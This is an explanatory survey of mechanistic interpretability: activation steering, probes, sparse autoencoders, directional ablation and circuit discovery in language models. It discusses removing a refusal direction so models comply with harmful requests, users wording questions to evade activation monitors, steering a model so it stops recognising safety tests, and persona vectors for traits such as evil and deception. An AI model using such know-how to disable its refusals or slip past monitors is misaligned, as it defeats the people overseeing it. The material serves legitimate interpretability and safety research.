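# Using mechanistic interpretability to steer, edit and monitor language models, and how each use is tested

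## What are the three uses, and what parts of a model do they work on?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of neural networks produce what the networks do. A researcher who tests a language model from the outside compares prompts with answers. A mechanistic researcher also examines the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer, and the learned weights that produce those numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that much of this work is motivated by safety. Researchers hope that looking inside models will help them detect and control behaviour that outside tests miss.

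Mechanistic interpretability has three practical uses. *Steering* changes the model's internal numbers while it runs, to change what it does. *Removal* deletes the parts of the model that seem to produce a behaviour. *Monitoring* leaves the model as it is and reads its internal numbers for signs of trouble, so that a person or another program can step in. A single finding about a model can suggest all three uses, but evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

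### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of layers. The easiest way to understand a transformer is to follow one token through the stack, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) does.

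The token first becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for it. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Every token in the text has its own residual-stream vector, which *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes as a channel that components at different layers share: an early component adds something, and a later one picks it up. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for one token at layer l as

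h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual-stream vector, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part and f(l) the output of its feed-forward part. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Apply it layer after layer, and the residual stream at any depth turns out to be the original embedding plus everything that the components have added so far. This is convenient for research. One can pick a single component's contribution out of the sum, and then change it or take it away.

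The attention part moves information from one token to another. It consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. At each token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that token and every earlier one, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. In the question "When was the player LeBron James born?", attention can carry information computed at "James" to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

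The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length: W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's *neurons*. After the last layer, the model turns the final residual-stream vector into one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. An *activation* is any vector that the model computes at a given layer and token during this process.

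### Directions and how to find them

Many neurons in a model respond to several concepts that have no apparent connection, which limits how well one can find a concept by looking for its neuron. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode many more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts have to share those numbers. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, much research has moved from single neurons to directions.

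A *direction* is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept or a behaviour. The dot product of an activation with a direction (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) measures how far the activation points that way. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can have a direction whose dot product with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding that direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite concepts and computations that it does not fit. The hypothesis combines a claim about reading activations with a claim about writing to them, and a direction could satisfy either claim without the other.

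*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all of this. The researchers looked for directions that track whether a model recognises the person or thing a question is about. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, complete facts about each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that the labels are rough, since a model can guess a fact correctly or fail on the particular facts they chose. They wanted to explain whether the chat version of the model answers a question or declines for lack of information. It should decline to give a birthday for a made-up basketball player, rather than invent one.

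Once the labels exist, the cheapest direction to compute is the *mean difference*. Run the model on both sets of questions, record the activation at the last token of each name, and average within each set. If μ1 is the average for unknown entities and μ0 the average for known ones, the direction is

Δμ = μ1 − μ0

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) used this method, which needs no training, to build directions for the same contrast between known and unknown.

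A *linear probe* is a small classifier that does need training. It computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, and training adjusts w and b so that, as often as possible, unknown entities get positive scores and known ones get negative scores. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what happens in each layer of a network. The vector w is also a direction, but training chooses it only to separate the two classes, so it may not point the same way as Δμ. A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of the activation's values can recover the property. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it can miss information that a more flexible probe would find.

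Labels play no part in training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few vectors out of a large dictionary, plus a constant:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Training penalises reconstruction error and having many terms active (nonzero) at once. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*, with a direction d that stays the same after training and a value a that depends on the input and is usually zero. Researchers label latents after training, by finding out what each one responds to. Ferrando and colleagues scored every latent by the share of unknown entities on which it was active, minus the share of known ones. To find a latent that worked for all four types of entity, they ranked latents by their score on their worst type. They also dropped any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-ranked unknown-entity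 latent responds to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men". A known-entity latent, found by the reverse score, responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

### Reading, writing and deleting

Monitoring reads the model's activations without changing its computation. While the model processes a question, a small program computes the probe's score, or the value of the unknown-entity latent, at the last token of the name. If the number passes a threshold, the program flags the answer, and the operator can hold it back or attach a warning. A probe or similar reader used this way on a model in use is called an *activation monitor*.

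Steering writes. Ferrando and colleagues add a latent's direction to the residual stream,

x → x + αd

at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. The number α sets the strength, and the values they chose make the added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself. If the latent does what its label suggests, adding the unknown-entity direction should make the model decline more often, and adding the known-entity direction should make it answer more often, even where it has nothing to answer with. Every later layer then computes from the altered vector. The edit can therefore reach parts of the computation that have nothing to do with recognising names, and any change beyond the intended one is a *side effect*.

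Removal deletes. If the target is a direction d of length one, the operation on an activation is

x → x − (x·d)d

which leaves a vector whose dot product with d is zero. This differs from steering with a negative α. Steering subtracts the same amount on every input, whereas deletion subtracts however much happens to be there, which may be nothing. Ferrando and colleagues make the deletion permanent by changing the weights: they adjust every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component can write anything along the unknown-entity direction.

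The target can also be a component, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. *Ablation* means removing a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or the value from another input. The choice of replacement can affect the result. A behaviour seldom depends on one component, so researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections that they think carries out a particular task. Ferrando and colleagues, following earlier work on other models, describe a circuit for recalling facts. In their description, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads extract the requested attribute and carry it to the end of the prompt. Someone trying to delete the model's recall of such facts might start with those later heads.

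Researchers find the members of a circuit mainly by *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the prompts are "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". Researchers copy an activation from the Italy run into the France run and check whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. They can measure the shift by taking the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" in the unpatched France run, then subtracting the same difference in the patched run. A large shift means that the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts. The test cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.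 Ablation is the special case of patching in which the replacement is supposed to carry no relevant information.

### What accuracy and AUROC measure

Researchers usually evaluate a probe with a classification score. *Accuracy* is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, which depends on the chosen threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

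Suppose a probe gives three unknown entities the scores 5, 4 and 1, and three known entities the scores 3, 2 and 0. There are nine ways to pair an unknown entity with a known one, and the unknown entity has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The probe labels five of the six entities correctly with the threshold at 3.5, but only four with the threshold at 2.5.

Both numbers measure agreement with labels on a fixed set of examples. Computing them requires only the detector's scores and the labels, so the model doesn't need to be running. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. The comparison fits because taking the readings doesn't change the model.

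Steering and removal do modify the model, so a score from an unmodified model doesn't show what they will do. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that probing measures whether information is available in an activation, not whether the model makes causal use of it. Barez and colleagues describe how a probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the concept. The activation may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, or the probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency does with part of speech. In the entity example, a probe might separate known names from unknown ones largely by how common their spelling is. It could score very well, yet adding its direction to the residual stream might not affect whether the model declines to answer.

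Monitoring seems less risky than steering or editing because a monitor only has to read the model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a mere correlation can be acceptable in a probe if it generalises to the inputs the probe will run on. A score on one fixed test set cannot establish that. A probe for unknown entities that was trained on players, films, cities and songs will be used on questions about medicines, court cases and the user's own relatives, and some users may word their questions to evade it. The cases worth catching may also be much rarer than in the test set, which would make a larger share of the probe's flags false alarms. Sharkey and colleagues want probes tested on data that differ from the training data in ways that matter for the task.

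A high AUROC therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that a feature tracks a concept. Che and Li call this association and distinguish it from three other claims. Control means that editing the feature changes the behaviour. Sufficiency means that copying the feature's ordinary values into an input that lacks the behaviour reproduces it. Dependence, the most demanding claim, means that the model's own computation relies on the feature. The evidence needed for a probe, latent or circuit depends on its use. Monitoring needs an association that holds on new inputs. Steering needs control with tolerable side effects. Removal needs something close to dependence, along with some assurance that the rest of the model will not keep producing the behaviour by another route.

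## How does activation steering work, and where does it fail?

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations. Most of the work is in choosing the vector, the layer, the tokens and the strength, and then finding out what else the addition changes.

### From contrasting prompts to a steered answer

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, for example, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that makes chat models decline harmful requests. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between its mean activations on the two sets. They held back another 32 instructions of each kind to check the direction.

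Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer, and at each of the fixed tokens that software inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would yield 160 candidate vectors. They tested the candidates on the held-back instructions and kept the most effective one, regardless of how well it separated the two sets of instructions. Deleting the vector had to stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it had to cause refusals of harmless ones, and the model's behaviour had to change as little as possible otherwise.

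Steering then replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the chosen vector and α the strength. Arditi and colleagues add the vector at every token, at the layer it came from, with α = 1. Since v is the difference between two averages, this moves a typical harmless instruction to roughly where the harmful ones lie. It worked on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. When they asked a steered Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

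Some studies search less thoroughly for the best layer to steer. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B for all fifty behaviours they studied. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, took their layers from earlier papers. They picked layers at the same relative depth for a larger model that those papers did not cover, and acknowledge that a better layer might have given different results. Middle layers are a common compromise, because the model may not yet represent the concept at an early layer, and a change made at a late layer leaves few layers to process it.

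A steering strength (α) chosen for one model means little on another, because the typical length of an activation differs between models. In Pinto (2026), *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the strongest setting was 13 for one model and 4,096 for another. Researchers therefore usually try a range of values.

### Adding, projecting out and setting

In the same notation, deleting a direction v of length one, also called *projecting it out*, is

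h' = h − (v·h)v

The third option is to set the feature to a chosen value c:

h' = h + (c − v·h)v

Suppose that v·h is −2, 1 and 4 on three prompts. Adding 3v changes these values to 1, 4 and 7, which keeps their order and the differences between them. Setting the value to c = 5 makes all three 5. Projecting out v makes all three 0, so it is the same as setting the value to c = 0. To set a sparse autoencoder latent with value a and direction d to c, the researcher adds (c − a)d.

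Deleting a direction sets v·h to zero, but zero may not mean that the concept is absent. If v·h averages 3 on ordinary text unrelated to the concept, deleting the direction puts the model in an unusual state on all such text. A large c can cause the same problem by pushing a feature beyond the values it takes on ordinary inputs.

The location of the edit also matters. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at only one layer, but they project it out at every layer and token because a later layer could otherwise add it back. Like Ferrando and colleagues, they can also make the removal permanent by editing the weights.

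Editing a model's weights can therefore amount to steering its activations. A widely read blog post reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, at mathematics by writing a program that changed some of its weights, and presented this as a new kind of programming. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to activation steering. Astra had detected that the small model tended to get stuck in loops, generated short texts with and without repetition, and computed a direction from the contrast. The edited weights push activations along that direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Projecting a direction v out of an activation h has the same form, with strength −v·h.

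The basic method dates from 2023. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) credit it to three groups, among them Turner and colleagues, whose method became known as activation addition, and Zou and colleagues, who gave the name *representation engineering* to a broader programme of reading and controlling models through their activations. Around the turn of 2024, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs of contrasting examples and became a standard baseline. The refusal direction came later in 2024.

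### Persona vectors and preventative steering

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues built a pipeline that produces such vectors, which they called *persona vectors*, for character traits including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A language model answers questions that invite the trait, once when prompted to show it and once when prompted to do the opposite. A second model filters out answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the target model on both sets of answers, average its activations over all the answer tokens in each set, and subtract one average from the other. A persona vector therefore reflects the model's state while it is producing the behaviour, whereas the refusal direction comes from just before the answer begins.

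The vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, can be subtracted while the model generates text. *Preventative steering* instead adds the vector during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and removes it afterwards, to keep the model from learning the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the vector already supplies the trait, so fitting the data requires less change to the weights.

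Grant and colleagues tested fine-tuning with a steering vector on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training data full of malicious answers. A judge model rated how evil the fine-tuned model was from 0 to 100. The model scored 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.3 after fine-tuning with the evil vector. On milder data, it scored 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it. The choice of vector mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place and the vector for sycophancy left 95%.

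Preventative steering also made models less likely to pick up a harmless habit. In one version of the training data, every malicious answer was also in capital letters, which a selective method should let the model learn. After training, undefended models wrote 99.4% of their text in capitals, but models with preventative steering wrote only 50.8%. Stronger steering stopped the malicious answers almost completely, but it also stopped the capitals.

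The usual explanation, that the vector does part of the work of fitting the data, is probably incomplete. If it were complete, the vector should make the data easier to predict, but Grant and colleagues found that it can make the data harder to predict at the strengths that protect the model. They also measured the gradient, which shows the direction in which training pushes each activation. Evil data pushed activations further along the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed that push. This fits their finding that preventative steering can lower a trait the model already has. After heavy training on evil data, further training with the vector left the trait score 61 points lower than further training without it. Something else must also contribute to the defence, because removing the gradient's component along the evil direction weakened it without eliminating it.

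### Behaviours and prompts that resist

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. Bas and Novak built vectors for fifty of them with the persona-vector method, and compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with simply telling it in the prompt how to behave. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For four of their five categories they give these averages:

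| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as pirate or vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge. That seems plausible for Marie Curie, since adding one fixed vector at every token is a poor way to convey biographical facts. The explanation fits the fifth category, style and format, less well. Double spacing responded to steering, while writing in capitals often came out worse than with a prompt, though neither requires knowledge.

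The steering strength, α, matters as much as the kind of behaviour. As Bas and Novak increased α, the behaviour peaked at a low to moderate value and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. These averages may understate how well steering works in practice, if they include strengths that nobody would choose. Still, they show that a model can score high on the behaviour even when it has stopped answering the question.

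An average over prompts hides a further problem. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at individual prompts that offer two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They compute the logit difference m between that answer and the other one, and call its change under steering the steering effect:

Δm = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

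A negative Δm means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on that prompt. The average effect can be positive even when this happens. For example, two prompts at +3 and one at −3 average +1. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All of them gave a positive average effect, but each often had the opposite effect on individual prompts.

Steering sometimes moves more prompts in the wrong direction than in the intended one. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) measured the share of prompts that moved as intended on ten sets of questions. With contrastive activation addition, the share was about 40% on several sets, including one on whether the model would coordinate with other AI systems. Their method, which tries several steering strengths on each prompt and measures the effect of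 each, raised the share to between 66% and 78%. At least a fifth of the prompts still did not move or moved backwards. Stronger steering did not fix these cases, since sets steered more strongly on average had no higher share of successes.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures into four types by the state of the model at the steered layer. In the most common type, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation points away from the steering direction before steering is applied. The paper concludes that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. Another reading is that these prompts start further from the target, so steering at the usual strength doesn't move them far enough. In 10% to 27% of failures, small disturbances at that layer have large and erratic effects. In another 10% to 35%, the prompt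 is indistinguishable from one where steering succeeds, and the desired token ranks second to fifth, so counting only the top token understates how well steering works.

Studies conflict on whether the separation between positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector will steer. Bas and Novak found no correlation (r = −0.045) between how far apart the examples were and how well the vector steered, while Braun and colleagues found that better separated examples give better steering. Both results may be right, because two clusters whose averages are far apart can still overlap if each cluster is spread out widely. Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the individual differences between positive and negative examples all point in a similar direction, which the distance between the averages does not capture. The two studies also measured different outcomes,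 as Braun and colleagues measured effects on two fixed answers and Bas and Novak had a judge score free text.

### From chat to agents

Researchers mostly tune steering on single questions in a chat. Many deployed models now run as agents, which repeatedly call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Pinto compared steering in the two settings on six open models. For each model in each setting, Pinto measured the effect of steering at a range of strengths, fitted a curve to the results, and found the strength at which the curve reached its halfway point.

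The steering vectors still worked in agents, but the strength needed to half suppress refusals changed for most models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in agents. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 17.0 to 6.2, so a setting tuned in chat would be far too strong in agents. Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of its chat strength, OLMo-2-7B also needed less than in chat, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear shift.

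Earlier work compared steering in agents and in chat using one ratio, the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat. Pinto shows that this ratio can mislead. On Llama it was 0.07 at one strength and 1.11 at another, so the same vector seems to lose nearly all its effect in agents or to gain some, depending on the strength tested. The evidence for upward shifts is thin, as it comes from Llama alone and is no longer statistically clear under a stricter analysis that Pinto also preregistered. The curve of effect against strength seems to need measuring on the agent itself, because Pinto predicted before the test that Gemma would need more strength as an agent, and it needed less.

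A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may also leave its decisions unchanged, so asking a steered model how much it likes risk is an easy but incomplete test of a vector for risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while the models filled in questionnaires and while they performed tasks that involved risk, using the same vectors at the same strength in both settings. Across nine ways of extracting vectors, the directions that changed the models' answers were largely separate from those that changed their actions.

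### Measuring side effects

In the most common check, a judge model rates whether the steered answers are coherent, meaning well formed and sensible in context. Capability tests go further by comparing the steered and unsteered models on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) recommends using small versions of such benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity on good ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. According to the post, many papers on steering omit such tests or use ones that understate the damage, although steering often harms performance considerably.

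A more sensitive measure compares the two models' predictions directly. Take a neutral text, one that has nothing to do with the target behaviour. At each of its T positions, the unsteered model gives each possible next token w a probability pₜ(w), and the steered model gives it qₜ(w). The average *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

D = (1/T) Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) log [ pₜ(w) / qₜ(w) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the steered and unsteered models' predictions are identical everywhere, and it grows as they become more different. If the unsteered model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and steering makes them 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence at that position is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, so it can stay the same when steering changes the probabilities of the other tokens, whereas the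 KL divergence reflects those changes.

The text has to be neutral because a large divergence on text that calls for the target behaviour may just mean that the steering works. But a vector that barely changes predictions on neutral text, such as encyclopedia articles, may still change how the model responds to a request for help with a crime. Averaging over thousands of tokens can also hide a large change at a few of them, and the divergence does not show whether a change is for better or worse.

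Tang and colleagues found the same limitation with coherence and MMLU when they applied preventative steering while fine-tuning three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy. Earlier work had recommended the method partly because it preserves MMLU scores. In their tests, MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, and coherence held steady, but refusals changed substantially. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the hallucination data complied with 72.3% of requests without steering and 4.4% at the highest steering strength. Steering affected refusals much more than it affected hallucination, its target, which was still at 77.3%.

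This side effect was welcome, but it may partly have reversed earlier damage, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal in the first place. Steering against sycophancy gave smaller and less consistent changes. Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant on HarmBench (from 8.2% to 11.9%) but slightly less compliant on the unsafe prompts of another test, XSTest. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance did not change on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be noise. The large ones are harder to explain that way, and measuring only coherence and MMLU would have missed them.

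### One vector, four tasks

Steering often relies on the assumption that a direction has one meaning. If so, adding more of the vector should produce more of the same behaviour, and adding two vectors together should produce both behaviours. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives counterexamples to both predictions in ordinary language models.

In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. The training included a penalty on KL divergence.

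Hewitt anticipates the objection that gradient descent built these vectors to do exactly this, and that a mean difference between natural examples might behave more sensibly. Hewitt replies that an average of high-dimensional activations is a strange object too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who wants to exclude them should say precisely what makes a vector natural. The reply is fair, but the experiments prove that such vectors exist without showing that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really behave linearly. In Bas and Novak's curves, a behaviour grows and then fades as strength increases, so mean differences are not perfectly linear either, though fading is a much smaller change than switching to another task.

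Under either view, testing a steering vector at α = 2 does not guarantee that it will work as intended at α = 4, and testing two vectors separately does not guarantee that they will work as intended together.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model in a state that no prompt could produce without steering. Intuitively, a model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and an arbitrary shift will almost never move one of them exactly onto another.

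Steering vectors come from the model's own activations, so Mishra and colleagues cannot treat them as arbitrary in the proof. They consider the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation that some other prompt produces, as a function of the model's weights. For common choices of the nonlinear function in the MLP, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so they only need to find one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero. They do this for mean-difference vectors. "Almost surely" here refers to the random weights from which training starts, and they argue that a finite amount of training preserves the property. A vector can still be designed to make a steered activation match another prompt's at one token, but they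 prove that the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

They also tested three small models with a refusal vector and an evil persona vector. An existing algorithm can reconstruct a prompt from the activations it produced by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model then gave its unsteered answer.

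The theorem concerns only exact matches, so even a shift too small to change a single word of the output would count as unreachable. The distance between steered states and the nearest state a prompt can produce is what matters in practice, but Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of near matches to future work. Their experiments found a clear gap, but they searched only prompts of the same length as the original. The theorem also does not cover models that use rounded, low-precision numbers, although one test on such a model gave the same result.

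A prompt can make a model behave much like a steered model even if it can't reproduce the steered model's activations. Mishra and colleagues gave models prompts with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With enough examples, the models began to comply, much as they do under steering, but their activations moved further from the steered activations.

This limits what one can infer from a steered model. If a vector makes an open model give dangerous instructions, the risk is real, because anyone who has the weights can add the vector. If the public can reach the model only through text, the same result shows that the model has the capability, but not that a user can bring it out. Conversely, a model that resists one steering vector may still give dangerous instructions in response to a clever prompt. Mishra and colleagues want evaluations to report vulnerability to steering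 and vulnerability to prompting separately. The same caution applies when developers steer a model during a safety test so that it no longer recognises that it is being tested. The steered model's behaviour is evidence about what the unsteered model would do, but users will never encounter the model in that steered state.

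## How is a circuit found, and do the scores pick out the right one?

Deleting a behaviour from a model requires knowing which components produce it, though steering does not. Circuit discovery is the search for those components. Researchers choose a task, measure how much each component matters to it, and keep the ones that matter most. They then ablate everything else and check whether the remaining components can still do the task.

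### A circuit for finishing a sentence

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and subtracted the logit for the wrong name from the logit for the right one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

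The next step is to choose a contrasting input, which should keep as much of the original as possible while removing what the task depends on. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names. "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" has the right grammar, but no name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't determine an answer. Copying an activation from this kind of sentence into the original removes the information about which name was repeated but preserves the information about grammar.

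Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, a version of activation patching that replaces only what a head sends along a chosen route. They first patched the direct route to the logits and found that three late heads did most to favour the right name. They called these heads name movers, because they attend to "Mary" and copy it. Patching the routes into the name movers revealed four heads that shift the name movers' attention away from "John". Patching the routes into those four revealed heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. Together, the heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

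The full circuit has 26 heads. Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating every head outside it and measuring the logit difference again. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the original 3.56. This is a *faithfulness* score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated.

A circuit could score highly and still leave out relevant heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Yet a simpler circuit without these backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which came within 0.46. They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same heads are removed from both. The two did so for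 most choices of heads, but a search for the worst choices found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) concludes that faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it.

### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose *edges* connect each component to the later ones that read its output. Starting from the model's output, it patches one edge at a time and measures how much a score m, such as the logit difference, changes. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and moves on to the edges that feed it. A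 higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model's behavior less closely.

Each test needs another run of the model, and there are many edges to test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. In the same study, extracting 75 circuits from five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters took roughly 736 GPU-hours.

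*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaced the separate runs with an approximation known as EAP (edge attribution patching). If a is the activation on an edge, the effect of patching is roughly

(a(contrasting) − a(original)) · ∂m/∂a

which is the change in the activation times the sensitivity of the score to that change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every edge at once. The approximation treats the score as a straight-line function of the activation, which it is not. A refinement called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest effects, averaged over many prompts.

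Ranking edges separately can produce a set that doesn't form a connected circuit. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests on models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. However, EAP-IG does very well on other tasks.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers usually replace a component's output with zero (*zero ablation*), its average over many prompts (*mean ablation*) or its value on another prompt (*resample ablation*). Suppose a head writes 5 + s along some direction, where the 5 means that a name comes next and s is +1 or −1 depending on which name. Zero ablation removes both the 5 and s. Mean ablation removes only s. Resample ablation keeps the 5 but replaces s with its value from another prompt, which may point to the wrong name. A circuit that leaves this head out can therefore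 get a different score with each type of ablation.

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output, and because setting that output to zero gave noisy results. The ACDC paper favors resampling because zeros and averages can both push activations too far from values the model could actually produce.

The choice of ablation method can even change which circuit counts as correct. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential. Earlier work had run three discovery methods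 with resampling but graded them against the zero-ablation circuit, which they did not fully recover. All three perfectly recovered the resampling circuit.

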